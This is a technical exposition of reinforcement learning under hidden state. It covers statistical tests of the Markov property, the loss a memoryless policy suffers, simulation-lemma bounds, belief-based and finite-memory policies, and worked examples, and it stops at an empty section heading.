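Developers of language-model agents often simulate the user with a second language model, which follows written instructions that the agent never sees. An instruction such as "refuse any refund that is not in cash" holds for the whole conversation, so an early refusal helps the agent predict later ones. The simulator includes this hidden variable. Variables that affect real users but are missing from the instructions are a harder problem. For example, a real user may lose patience after the third repeated question.

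*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating the deployment failures of such agents as a sim-to-real problem, and recommends testing the agents with tools that sometimes time out. A real service that has failed often stays down for a while, so one timeout predicts another. A benchmark that draws timeouts independently for each call misses this dependence and adds only noise. Some of the other failures the paper describes do not involve memory. GPT-5 could observe the language of each request, but its error rate in calling tools rose from 13.5% to 28.5% when requests came in Chinese instead of English, because it copied Chinese words into fields that required English.

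In an auction, the hidden variable may be another party's memory. Wang and colleagues give learning to bid as an example in which the environment depends on history because the agent interacts with it strategically. A rival who has lost five auctions in a row may start to bid more, even though the current auction looks the same as the first. A simulator that replays the rival's recorded bids omits this response. An agent could win cheaply forever in that simulator by bidding just above the rival's usual price, but the same policy would drive the price up in reality. *Real-time Bidding Strategy in Display Advertising* (2022) describes a bidding agent whose state contains only the previous time slot's results, and lists the omission of earlier slots and the agent's own actions as a limitation.

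### Hidden state or a wrong parameter?

Suppose a simulator predicts that the walking robot will slip on 5% of steps, but the real robot slips on 12%. The friction value may be wrong, or the simulator may not model the robot's feet staying wet. Both explanations fit the average, but the order of the slips can distinguish them. If friction is the only problem, the chance of a slip in a given posture is 12% whatever happened before. If wetness persists, the chance is 28% just after a slip and 10% just after a clean step. In 500 real steps, about 60 will follow a slip and 440 will follow a clean step. Wet feet would produce about 17 slips in the 60 steps and 43 in the 440, while wrong friction would produce about 7 and 53.

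In any simulator, a wrong parameter produces errors that depend on the current state and action, while a missing variable with memory produces errors that the past still helps to predict after accounting for the current state and action.

Every test based on this principle needs real data, because data from a Markov simulator will always pass. The hidden variable also has to vary in the data. In the two-action example, records from a single machine would pass too. A battery's effect will not show up in runs that all start with a full charge and last two minutes.

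### A statistical test of the Markov property

The test in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* checks whether the past and future are linked in any way that the present does not explain. It uses two learned predictors. Given the current state and action, one predicts the next state and the other predicts the previous state and action. The test multiplies the two predictors' errors at each step and averages the products. Under the Markov property, the average should be close to zero because the two predictors' errors are unrelated. The average stays centred on zero if either predictor is accurate, which helps because learned predictors are never perfect. The predictors target 100 random wave-shaped functions of the states, rather than the states themselves, so that the test can detect dependence of any form. The test repeats the calculation with the past and future further apart,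 and rejects the Markov property if the largest average exceeds a threshold.

An engineer can choose how much history to keep by lengthening the window until the test no longer rejects. The paper does this with hourly records of blood glucose, food, exercise and insulin from six people with diabetes over eight weeks. The p-values for windows of one to four hours were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068, so with a threshold of 0.01 the procedure stopped at four. A policy learned with four hours of history had an estimated value of −52.6, the best of ten window lengths, against −90.8 with one hour. Four hours is not clearly the best choice, though, because two hours gave −57.5 and eight gave −54.9.

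The test is less reliable when the evidence is weak. In the Tiger problem, a standard example, a tiger stays behind one of two doors and each act of listening indicates the correct door 70% of the time. After hearing the tiger on the left, a listener will hear it there again with probability 64% if the sound before that also came from the left, and 50% if it came from the right. With 50 to 200 runs of 20 steps and a 10% false-alarm rate, the test detected the hidden state more than half the time in almost all settings, but far from always. It also rejected longer windows less often. A long window may therefore pass because it contains enough history or because the test is too weak to detect what is missing.

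*Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that testing for independence is much harder when it is conditional on continuous variables, and that adding past steps to the state adds more of these variables. Later versions of the test use deep generative models to handle this problem. The original test also assumes that the data collector chose actions from the current state alone, so it does not apply to logs from a controller with memory. If a test rejects the Markov property, the engineer still does not know how strong the dependence is, which variable is missing or whether it affects the reward.

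### Two estimates of the same value

Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, look for hidden state by comparing estimates of how much reward a policy will earn from a given observation. Monte Carlo estimation averages the rewards that actually followed. One-step temporal-difference learning, or TD(0), adds the next reward to the estimated value of the next observation, which assumes that the observation summarizes everything relevant. TD(λ) blends the two methods, with λ = 0 giving TD(0) and λ = 1 giving Monte Carlo. The lambda discrepancy is the size of the difference between the estimates for two values of λ, taken over all observations and actions.

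The two-action example shows how a discrepancy arises. Suppose a policy chooses a₁ 90% of the time on many machines, half in each setting. Its average reward per attempt is 0.8 on machines in setting 1 and −0.8 on the others, so the overall average is 0. After a success, the machine is in setting 1 with probability 0.9, so the average reward on each later attempt is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.64. Monte Carlo estimation captures this, but TD(0) does not, because every success leads back to the initial state I, whose average value is 0. If the policy chose each action half the time, both estimates would be 0 and would not reveal the hidden setting.

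The theory allows for exceptions like that policy. Allen and colleagues prove that the discrepancy is always zero when the observations are Markovian, and that if any policy produces a nonzero discrepancy, almost every policy does. In that case, a small change to a policy that gives zero is enough to make the discrepancy nonzero. In a maze where the agent has to remember a colour from the start, the discrepancy grew as they made more positions look alike. They also trained recurrent networks to reduce the discrepancy, and these networks scored higher on four large partially observable tasks.

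The measure misses some hidden state under every policy. In Allen and colleagues' Parity Check environment, the agent sees two colours in turn and must choose a direction according to whether they match. Each colour alone predicts nothing, so every observation has an average return of zero and the two estimates always agree. Giving the agent a single bit of memory, even one that it updates at random, almost always reveals the hidden state. The proofs also concern fully converged value estimates, and estimates from limited data may differ for reasons other than hidden state. A robot must also run the policy in reality long enough to estimate its value twice.

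### Predicting the simulator's errors

The most direct check is to set the simulator to each observed state in a real run, apply the recorded action, and subtract the predicted next state from the real one. The engineer then trains two models to predict these errors, one from the current state and action, and the other from those plus earlier steps. If the second model does better on data that neither was trained on, the simulator is missing something that depends on earlier steps.

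*Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026) presents a similar check that uses a fitted model in place of the simulator. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, first predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. Two linear models then predict the forest's errors, one from the current step only and the other from two earlier steps as well. The score is the fraction by which adding the earlier steps reduces the remaining squared error, with negative values set to zero.

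In CartPole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, the score was 0.00 when the policy received all four state variables and 0.42 when Mysore removed the two velocities. Without the velocities, a memoryless policy earned a reward of 43 out of 500, and one that received the last three observations earned 500. But the score without velocities was only 0.002 when the data came from a random policy, so an engineer who tested the system with random commands would have concluded that nothing was missing.

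In a larger experiment with less encouraging results, Mysore added noise that persisted from step to step and checked whether the score rose as the noise became more persistent. Across 16 combinations of task and learning algorithm, the score rose in seven, fell in eight and showed no clear trend in one. The failures occurred mostly in tasks with few variables, where the forest was flexible enough to fit the noise along with the dynamics, leaving no error for history to explain.

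A simulator whose parameters are already fixed cannot absorb noise in this way, but if a parameter is wrong, the errors may depend on the current state in a way that a linear model cannot fit. Earlier states may then seem to improve predictions only because they resemble the current one. To rule this out, the engineer needs a flexible model of how the errors depend on the current state, but a model that is too flexible will absorb noise again. Noisy sensors also make hidden variables harder to detect, because averaging several readings improves predictions even when the simulator's physics is complete.

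The window also has to match the variable's timescale. At 50 decisions per second, two earlier steps cover 40 milliseconds, which is enough to detect a vibrating link but may miss a hot motor whose effect on any single step is small. For slow variables, an engineer can give the second model summaries such as the average motor effort over the past ten minutes, or compare the simulator's errors at the start and end of long runs.

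## What a memoryless policy gets wrong

The reward a policy loses by ignoring a hidden variable depends on how the variable changes the best action, and can range from zero to almost all the reward available in the task. Detecting the variable therefore does not show how large the loss is.

### Situations that look alike

*State-Free Deterministic Policies* (Kaelbling, 1996) describes a robot that has to get from an office to a printer. When it leaves the office, it is likely to end up in one of two hallways that look the same but require different actions. A memoryless policy applies the same rule in both hallways, so it is wrong in one of them. If the rule is deterministic, the robot never arrives on some trips, so the average number of steps to the printer is infinite. The initial state I in the two-action example poses the same conflict.

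When actions are continuous, a memoryless policy may settle on a compromise that suits neither hidden state. Suppose an arm lifts crates that look the same, but half are empty and need a force of 20 newtons, while the other half are full and need 60. If the penalty is the squared error, the best single force is 40 newtons, which jerks the empty crates upward and leaves the full ones on the floor. The two-action example has no middle action, so the closest thing to a compromise is to choose between the two at random, with equal probability, before each attempt. This gives an average reward of 0 in either setting, while the right action would give 1 every time.

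A memoryless policy also repeats its mistakes, because nothing in its input records them. If it always chooses a₁ on a machine in setting 2, it fails every time. Loch and Singh (1998), in *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy*, found a milder case in a maze of 11 squares. The agent detects only whether there is a wall immediately to its left or right, so three of the squares look the same. In one of them, a step east leads to a penalty, so the best memoryless policy goes north in all three. In another, the top left corner, the agent should go east, but it keeps pushing north against the wall. It escapes only when a move slips east, which happens one time in ten, so it needs ten attempts on average. The policy averages a reward of 0.024 per step. When Loch and Singh added the previous observation to the input, the best policy averaged 0.1124.

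### What the simulator promises

In the two-action example, rewards arrive at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on. With a discount factor of 0.9, a policy that always succeeds has a value of

0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.81) = 0.9 / 0.19 = 4.74.

Always choosing a₁ has a value of 4.74 in a simulator fitted to a machine in setting 1, but −4.74 on a machine in setting 2, where it always fails. The simulator built from the informed operator's logs gives both actions a 90% chance of success. The average reward per attempt is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the predicted value of always choosing either one is 0.8 × 4.74 = 3.79.

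| | Always a₁ | Always a₂ | Coin toss each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator from one machine in setting 1 | 4.74 | −4.74 | 0 |
| Simulator from random actions on many machines | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulator from the informed operator's logs | 3.79 | 3.79 | 3.79 |
| Real machine in setting 1 | 4.74 | −4.74 | 0 |
| Real machine in setting 2 | −4.74 | 4.74 | 0 |
| Real average, settings equally likely | 0 | 0 | 0 |

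The simulator based on the operator's logs predicts the wrong reward for every policy in the table. It also rewards the actions equally, so training chooses between them arbitrarily. The simulator based on random actions predicts the correct average reward, but no real machine gives a reward of 0 to a policy that always chooses the same action.

If a policy that always chooses a₁ runs on a machine in setting 2, its sim-to-real gap, as Chen and colleagues define it, is 4.74 − (−4.74) = 9.47. More training in the first simulator would not reduce the gap, because the policy is already optimal there.

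Training can even steer a policy towards situations where the simulator makes the task easier than it really is. Deng and colleagues trained policies to navigate a maze in a simulator that treats the robot as a moving point. The policies learned aggressive paths that were almost optimal for a point. When the researchers transferred them directly to a more detailed simulation of a four-legged robot, the robot immediately collided with the walls at the corners.

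### How large the loss can be

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) showed in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* that confusing just two states can greatly reduce the reward a controller earns. In their two-state example, the controller receives the same observation in both states and has two actions, A and B. The right action is B in state 1 and A in state 2. The right action earns a reward of R and moves the system to the other state. The wrong action earns −R and leaves the system where it is.

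With R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, a controller that sees the state earns 1 at every step, for a value of 10. A deterministic memoryless policy has to choose the same action every time. At best, its first action is right and moves the system to the state where that action is wrong. The system then stays there, and the policy earns −1 at every later step. Its value is at most 1 − 9 = −8, at least 18 less than the controller's. In general, the minimum loss is 2γR / (1 − γ).

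Singh and colleagues conclude that the loss can be arbitrarily high, since R can be any size. But increasing R also widens the range of possible values, so the loss is more informative as a share of that range. Here the range runs from −10 to 10, and the deterministic policy loses 18 out of 20, or 90%. This share approaches 100% as the discount factor approaches 1.

Randomizing helps because it frees the system from the state where a fixed action is always wrong. A policy that chooses A or B with equal probability at each step has a value of 0, far better than −8 but still 10 below the optimum. Alternating between A and B does better still. Even if the first action is wrong, every later one is right, so the value is at least −1 + 9 = 8. Singh and colleagues point out that this policy needs to keep track of time, which is a form of memory.

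Neither a coin toss nor alternation raises the average in the two-action example, because the controller's actions do not affect the hidden setting. If the two settings are equally likely, alternation and every memoryless policy have an average value of 0. A coin toss does remove the risk of earning −4.74, which matters to a designer who cares about the worst machine as well as the average.

Researchers disagree about how often randomizing helps in practice. Van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025), in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, list several studies in which randomized memoryless policies beat deterministic ones, but also a more recent one that casts doubt on how general the advantage is. They prefer deterministic policies where predictability and safety are essential. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* proves that there is always an optimal memoryless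 policy that needs only a limited amount of randomness, which makes the choice less stark.

### Finding the best memoryless policy

Even if a good memoryless policy exists, standard algorithms may not find it. Q-learning estimates the value of each action by adding its immediate reward to the discounted value of the best action at the next observation. Singh and colleagues prove that with hidden state and a fixed exploration policy, these estimates still converge, but to values that depend on how often the policy visits each hidden state.

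In the two-state example, a learner that explores by choosing A 90% of the time spends 90% of its time in state 1, because A is wrong there and leaves it in place. When it tries B, it succeeds 90% of the time and earns 0.8 on average. Q-learning therefore values B at 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8. But a policy that always chooses B earns at most −8, because the system moves to state 2, where B is wrong, and stays there. The error occurs even though the learner collected all its data on the real system rather than in a simulator. The data stopped being representative as soon as the learner's behavior changed.

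Van Zuijlen and Antunes describe a related problem for policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. In an MDP, the algorithm can improve the rules for all time steps at once. With hidden state, a new rule at one step changes which hidden states are likely at later steps, which changes the best rules for those steps. It also changes the value of earlier decisions. Their algorithm therefore improves the rule for one step at a time and updates its calculations before moving to another. The expected return never falls, but the algorithm can stop at a policy that can't be improved by changing any single step, even if a better policy exists.

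Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-complete, as Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011) restate in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*. An efficient method for every case would therefore also solve a large class of famously hard problems efficiently.

The difficulty shows up in a logic puzzle with many variables and a list of conditions, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". A machine secretly picks one condition at random and shows the controller the names of its variables one at a time. The controller answers "true" or "false" to each, and wins if any answer satisfies the condition. A deterministic memoryless controller must give the same answer whenever it sees the same variable, so it is certain to win only if its answers satisfy every condition at once. Finding such answers is the satisfiability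 problem, which is NP-complete.

Finding the best memoryless policy remains NP-hard even when the policy can make random choices. Vlassis and colleagues prove this for a controller that observes nothing and uses the same probabilities at every step. Their construction is equivalent to a patrol robot in a building where every room has three neighbors. At each step the robot picks a room to visit, and it receives a penalty if the new room is the same as the last one or next to it. Apart from a fixed initial penalty, the best policy chooses with equal probability among the largest possible set of rooms in which no two are neighbors, and finding that set is NP-hard. The hidden state is the robot's own last choice. A robot that remembered it could avoid the penalty at every step after the first, and finding a policy that does so is trivial.

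### Why the simulation lemma does not apply directly

An engineer may hope to limit the damage by checking how accurate the simulator is. The usual theoretical tool is the simulation lemma, which compares the value of one policy in two MDPs with the same states and actions. Let ε be the largest share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong next states, over all states and actions. If both MDPs have the same rewards, between 0 and 1, the lemma as Lobel and Parr (2024) give it in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* reduces to

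| real value − simulated value | ≤ γε / (1 − γ)².

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) is the most reward that a wrong next state can cost, and the other appears because the simulator can be wrong at every step. Lobel and Parr show that this overestimates the damage, because over many steps it counts more misplaced probability than exists. They track how much the two predicted distributions over states still overlap. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε of the overlap, which gives the bound

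1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

This is the best possible bound under these conditions. Lobel and Parr also show that the best policy in the simulator falls short of the best policy in the real environment by at most twice the bound.

For example, if a simulator has a slip rate of 5% and the true rate is 12%, it assigns 7% of the probability to the wrong outcomes. With a discount factor of 0.9, the maximum value is 10, and the original lemma limits the error to 6.3 while the improved one limits it to 3.9. With a discount factor of 0.99, the maximum value is 100. The original limit is then 693, which is useless because the error can't exceed 100, and the improved limit is 87.

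Both versions of the lemma compare the simulator's kernel with a real one. In the two-action example, each machine has its own kernel, but a simulator fitted to the opposite wiring puts all the probability on the wrong next states, so the lemma allows the largest possible error. A kernel that covers all machines would have to include the setting as a state variable. The simulator has no such variable, so the two MDPs would have different state spaces.

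The last option is to use average frequencies as the real kernel. The simulator fitted to random actions matches these exactly, giving each action a 50% chance of success, so ε = 0 and the lemma would guarantee perfect predictions. But suppose each run ends at the first success, as it might for a gripper that has to pick up a single part. For a policy that always chooses a₁, the simulator predicts a value of 0. Half of the real machines succeed immediately and earn 0.9, while the other half fail forever and earn −4.74, so the true average is −1.92. The simulator still gives a₁ a 50% chance of success after each failure, but on a real machine one failure means that a₁ will never work.

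The average frequencies also depend on the policy, as they did in the operator's logs. If the policy always chooses a₁ and gives up after 100 attempts, each machine in setting 1 contributes one success and each machine in setting 2 contributes 100 failures, for a success rate of about 1%. Kaelbling makes the same point about planning with observed frequencies. Executing the new policy changes the transition probabilities, so the ones used to plan it no longer hold.

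*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the lemma that adds a term for the difference between the policy that collected the data and the policy being evaluated. This version still assumes a single true transition model. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that progress must come from better objectives for training the simulator, because the lemma's dependence on model error and horizon is already tight. A better objective would still leave the gripper's simulator without a variable for the wiring. A bound that covers hidden state has to compare predictions after each history, or after a compressed summary of it.

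### When the present is enough

Not every hidden variable calls for memory. For the walking robot's wet feet, the answer depends on the penalty for a slip. Suppose the reward is 1 for a long stride and 0.9 for a short one. The long stride slips on 5% of dry steps and 40% of wet ones, and the short stride on 2% and 10%. If the penalty is 10, the long stride's expected reward is 0.5 on dry feet and −3 on wet feet, while the short stride's is 0.7 and −0.1. The short stride is better in both cases, so a memoryless policy loses nothing. With the same slip rates but a penalty of only 2, the long stride is slightly better on dry feet, at 0.9 against 0.86, and much worse on wet feet, at 0.2 against 0.7. The better stride then depends on whether the feet are wet, which a memoryless policy can't infer from earlier steps.

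Loch and Singh tested a larger maze in which many squares look alike but usually require the same move. The agent sees only the eight squares around it. Summed over one run from each of the 46 starting squares, the best memoryless policy takes 416 steps to reach the goal, 3% more than the 404 taken by an agent that knows its position. The maze has about 10¹⁸ deterministic memoryless policies. Littman had found the best one with a computationally intensive search, and Loch and Singh matched it with Sarsa(λ), a standard learning algorithm that credits each reward to earlier choices as well as the latest one.

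Feedback can also make memory unnecessary, even if the best action depends on the hidden variable. Suppose a robot is following a straight line, and a steady crosswind of unknown direction pushes it 1 cm sideways at every step. If the policy ignores the robot's position, the robot will be a meter off course after 100 steps. If a memoryless policy observes the robot's offset from the line and steers back by half that offset at each step, the robot will settle 2 cm away, where the correction cancels the wind. The same rule works for wind from either side because the robot's current position shows which way to steer.

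Feedback works only if the effect of the hidden variable remains visible and the correction pushes in the right direction. In the two-action example, the effect doesn't remain visible because the system returns to I after every attempt. If a technician had reversed the leads of the robot's steering motor, the same feedback rule would increase the robot's distance from the line by half at every step. Even without wind, an error of 1 cm would grow to 58 cm in ten steps.

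Good memoryless policies seem fairly common on benchmarks. Van Zuijlen and Antunes cite a study in which memoryless policies came within 20% of the optimal value on 60% of a large set of partially observable problems. In a simulated office with unreliable sensors, Loch and Singh found a memoryless policy that reached the goal within 251 steps in 77% of trials. Two earlier policies that used memory reached it in 45% and 59% of trials, although the better of the two was faster when it succeeded. An optimal policy with memory could not have done worse than the memoryless one, but the two earlier policies came from approximate planning methods, whose errors reduced success more than the lack of memory did.

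## What memory can recover

A policy with memory does not have to store the full history. It can store the belief instead, without any loss of reward.

### Why the belief is enough

If two histories end in the same observed state and the same belief about the hidden state, any action has the same average reward and the same probability of each next observation after both, because the averages over the hidden state use the same weights. The next belief follows from the current belief, the action and the new observation by Bayes' rule, so the same action and observation again lead to equal beliefs. Since this holds at every later step, the future doesn't depend on which of the two histories occurred, and an action that is best after one is best after the other.

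Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues (2024), in *The Wasserstein Believer*, write the belief update in a form that separates prediction from correction. If x is the full state, including its hidden part, and o is the new observation, then

b′(x′) = O(o | x′, a) · Σ P(x′ | x, a) · b(x) / P(o | b, a).

The sum over x gives the predicted probability of the new state x′. The factor O(o | x′, a), the probability of the observation in that state, corrects the prediction, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

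Suppose wet feet dry with probability 1/12 at each step and dry feet get wet with probability 1/48, so that the robot's feet are wet 20% of the time in the long run. After one slip, the robot's belief that its feet are wet is 67%. By the next step, this falls to 62% because the feet may have dried, and a step without a slip lowers it to 51%.

With the belief in place of the state, the Bellman equation holds again:

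V(b) = max over a of [ r(b, a) + γ · Σ P(o | b, a) · V(b′) ].

Here r(b, a) is the average reward for action a under belief b, and the sum runs over the possible observations. Control is Markovian over beliefs, so some fixed rule from beliefs to actions is optimal. The equation also accounts for the value of information, because an action with a poor immediate reward may be best if it leads to a more useful belief.

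### What memory earns in the two-action example

When the two settings are equally likely, every memoryless policy has an average value of 0 in the two-action example. A controller that remembers its last attempt can choose at random once, then repeat the action if it succeeded and switch if it failed. The first attempt earns 0 on average and every later one earns 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value is

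0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + 0.9⁷ + … = 0.729 / 0.19 = 3.84.

A controller that knew the setting from the start would earn 4.74. The difference of 0.9 is the cost of one blind attempt.

If the setting flips with probability q between attempts, the last outcome still shows what the setting was, but the setting is unchanged only with probability 1 − q. Each later attempt therefore earns (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q on average, and the total is (1 − 2q) × 3.84.

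| Chance of a flip (q) | Remembering the last attempt | Sensor that reports the current setting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.84 | 4.74 |
| 0.1 | 3.07 | 4.74 |
| 0.3 | 1.53 | 4.74 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4.74 |

At q = 0.5, the setting is effectively redrawn before every attempt, so memory doesn't help. Above 0.5, the best rule reverses, and the controller should switch after a success and repeat after a failure. A setting that flips 90% of the time is as predictable as one that flips 10% of the time, so the value at q = 0.9 is 3.07, the same as at q = 0.1.

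### The cost of exact planning

Planning over beliefs is far harder than planning in an MDP. Planning in an MDP with at most K states, K actions and K time steps takes on the order of K⁴ operations (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026, *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*). Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that exact planning in POMDPs is PSPACE-hard, so it is at least as hard as every problem in NP and probably harder. Finding a policy within a constant error of the best is still hard (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022, *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*). If the horizon is infinite and rewards are discounted, no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether some policy reaches a given value.

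The problem is hard partly because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. Planning on a grid of beliefs avoids this, but the grid grows quickly with the number of hidden values. If each probability in a belief is a multiple of 10%, the grid has 11 points for two hidden values, 92,378 for ten and about 20 million for twenty. Golowich and colleagues point out that when the only unknown is which of two MDPs the controller faces, the belief is one number and the old grid methods are efficient.

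Another drawback matters more for sim-to-real transfer. Updating the belief requires the hidden variable's transition and observation probabilities. An engineer whose simulator omits wetness doesn't have these probabilities, no matter how fast the computer is.

### Windows, recurrent networks and latent vectors

The practical substitutes all have the same form. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) describes a controller that keeps a summary of the past, updates it from the old summary, the latest action and the new observation, and acts on the summary alone. The belief is one such summary, and so is a window of recent steps, which drops the oldest step as each new one arrives.

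Even a step counter can be a useful summary. In one of Sinha and Mahajan's examples, the controller moves along a row of positions, each one of two colors, and observes only the color of its current position. The right action gives a reward of 1 and moves it forward, while the wrong one gives a reward of -1 and sends it back to the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best fixed rule for choosing actions from colors has a value of 4.02. Because nothing in the system is random, the controller's position can be worked out from its step count, and a controller that uses this count achieves a value of 10.

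A window is simple and needs no model, but it discards evidence that may still be valid. Suppose that in the two-action example the setting never changes, but the right action leads to G only 80% of the time and the wrong one 20% of the time. Each attempt then indicates the correct setting with probability 80%. A controller that relies on only the last attempt will choose the right action 80% of the time, however long it runs. One that uses the setting indicated by most of the last five attempts will be right 94% of the time. A running tally of all the attempts requires storing only one number, and the mistakes of a controller that uses it become rarer as the run continues.

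A recurrent network can learn an update like this tally. At every step it recomputes a vector of numbers from the previous vector and the new input, and training determines what the vector retains. Avalos and colleagues warn that the vector is not guaranteed to retain what the best policy needs.

One method trains a compact model of the environment, then trains a second network to approximate the Bayes update inside that model. A learned latent vector describes a probability distribution over the model's states, and the policy acts on that vector. There are proven bounds on how far the resulting values can be from the true ones. The method needs the true state during training, so it covers only variables that the simulator contains.

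### How good a summary has to be

*Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) defines an information state as a summary of the history that, together with the action, determines the expected reward and the probabilities of the summary's own next value. Such a summary is as good as the full history for choosing actions.

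An information state can be much simpler than a belief. In one example, a machine wears through a series of conditions, and a controller decides when to stop and inspect it, then whether to repair or replace it. The machine's condition after the last inspection and the time since then form an information state. The controller can track both without knowing how fast the machine wears, but it still needs that knowledge or experience to choose the best inspection time.

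Their main theorem covers summaries that meet the conditions approximately. Let σ(h) be the summary of history h, and let a designer build a model with predicted rewards r̂ and predicted transitions P̂ between summaries. For every history and action, suppose that

- the average reward differs from r̂(σ(h), a) by at most ε, and
- P̂ assigns at most a share δ of the probability to the wrong next summaries.

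The designer solves the Bellman equation in this model and obtains values V̂ and a policy. In the real system, this policy falls short of the best history-dependent policy by at most

2 · (ε + γ · ρ · δ) / (1 − γ).

The factor ρ converts misplaced probability into lost reward. With δ measured as above, ρ is the difference between the largest and smallest values of V̂. The factor 1/(1 − γ) adds up the errors over time. The 2 appears because the model may overestimate the value of the chosen policy and underestimate that of the best one. Unlike the simulation lemma, the theorem compares predictions after each history, so it still applies when the real system has a state variable that the model lacks.

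The theorem also covers a memoryless policy, whose summary is just the current observation. In the two-action example, the designer's model would give each action a 50% chance of success. The observed state determines the reward, so ε = 0. Once the controller has tried an action, the true chance of success is 0 or 1, so δ = 0.5. The model's values for G, I and B are 1, 0 and −1, so ρ = 2. The bound is then 2 × 0.9 × 2 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 18, which is useless because the best and worst possible values differ by only 9.47.

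Sinha and Mahajan state a sharper version in which the errors can differ from step to step. The model is correct about the first attempt and about every return to I, so only the second and later attempts contribute:

2 × 0.9 × 2 × 0.5 × (0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …) = 7.67.

This is exactly twice the true loss of 3.84. If the summary also includes the last action and its outcome, both errors are zero for any q, and the bound shows that the policy is optimal.

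A designer can't check ε and δ after every possible history of a real robot, but can reduce both errors on recorded data. Subramanian and colleagues propose using a weighted sum of their squares as a training objective, and Deng and colleagues train a recurrent encoder with losses of this kind. Sinha and Mahajan report that adding such an objective significantly improved learning in the larger grid-world tasks of one benchmark. The added objective made no measurable difference for algorithms whose value estimator already had the true state during training.

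### When a short window is enough

If two observers start with different beliefs about the robot's feet and then receive the same observations, their beliefs may converge. When they do, what happened before the observers started no longer matters, and a window of recent steps gives nearly the same belief as the full history. This convergence is called filter stability.

Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies*, turn this idea into a method. For each possible window, they compute the belief that follows from a fixed initial guess. These beliefs are finite in number, so they can solve an ordinary MDP over them. The loss is at most a constant times the average error that the wrong initial guess leaves at the end of the window.

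That error shrinks exponentially with the length of the window if

α = (1 − transition overlap) × (2 − observation overlap)

is less than 1. The transition overlap is the least probability that any two hidden states have in common in their predictions of the next state, whatever the action. The observation overlap is the same quantity for the readings they produce. After n steps, the average distance between the two observers' beliefs is at most 2αⁿ, where 2 means complete disagreement.

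When wetness is the only hidden variable and slips are the only evidence of it, slip rates of 5% and 40% have an overlap of 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.65. If feet stay wet for three steps on average and are wet 20% of the time, the transition overlap is 0.42 and α is 0.79, so the distance after 20 steps is at most 0.017. If they stay wet for a dozen steps on average, the transition overlap falls to 0.10 and α rises to 1.21, so the theorem gives no guarantee. The theorem never applies to a hidden variable that stays fixed, such as a payload, because the transition overlap is then zero and α is at least 1.

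Better sensors do not help to meet this condition, because they reduce the observation overlap and so increase α. The guarantee relies on the hidden variable itself changing until its old value no longer matters. One of Kara and Yüksel's bounds also requires a discount factor below 0.2 when a constant that measures how strongly the next belief depends on the current one equals 1. Most control tasks use a discount factor of 0.9 or more.

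Golowich and colleagues rely on the sensors instead. They call a system observable if the distance between the readings predicted from any two beliefs is at least a fraction g of the distance between the beliefs. If there are S hidden states and one of two observers starts from a uniform belief, the average distance between their beliefs after t steps is at most S · (1 − g⁴)ᵗ. The theorem requires no assumption about the transitions, so the hidden variable may stay fixed forever. In that case, the observers come to agree because both infer the same value from the readings.

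For instance, a moisture sensor that is right 80% of the time has g = 0.6, and 39 readings are enough to bring the distance below 0.01. If slips are the only evidence, g is 0.35 and guaranteeing the same distance takes 351 steps. These are upper limits, so the beliefs may converge sooner.

Short windows also make planning easier. Golowich and colleagues find near-optimal policies for observable systems in quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. They also show that no polynomial-time algorithm exists if a standard complexity assumption holds.

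However, observability is a strict condition because it requires at least as many possible readings as hidden states. A yes-or-no slip signal therefore cannot satisfy it for three levels of grip. If the slip rates are 5%, 22.5% and 40%, the chance of a slip in one step is 22.5% whether the grip is certain to be at the middle level or equally likely to be at either extreme, so one step cannot distinguish these cases.

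The two-action example fails the condition too. The controller observes I in both settings, so g = 0, even though a single attempt reveals the setting. *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory* (Efroni, Jin and colleagues, 2022) studies systems in which the last m steps always determine the hidden state. For example, one camera image shows where a robot is, and a few recent images also show how fast it is moving. A window of m steps is then enough for an optimal policy, but the data needed to learn a good policy can grow as the number of actions to the power m. With four actions and a window of ten steps, that number is about a million.

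Dobson and colleagues give a planning guarantee that covers the two-action example and does not require old history to become irrelevant. They call a system decodable if a guess based only on the current observation can be right with at least some fixed probability in every hidden state. Each observation in the example fits two hidden states, so a random guess is right half the time, and the chance of at least one correct guess in ten steps is 99.9%. The planner cannot identify the correct guess, but it can approximate the belief by keeping a probability distribution over how long ago the last correct guess occurred.

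Decodability makes a good policy easier to compute but does not guarantee that the policy achieves high reward. A controller that gets no information about a hidden coin toss can still decode it with probability one half by guessing.

### When memory does not help

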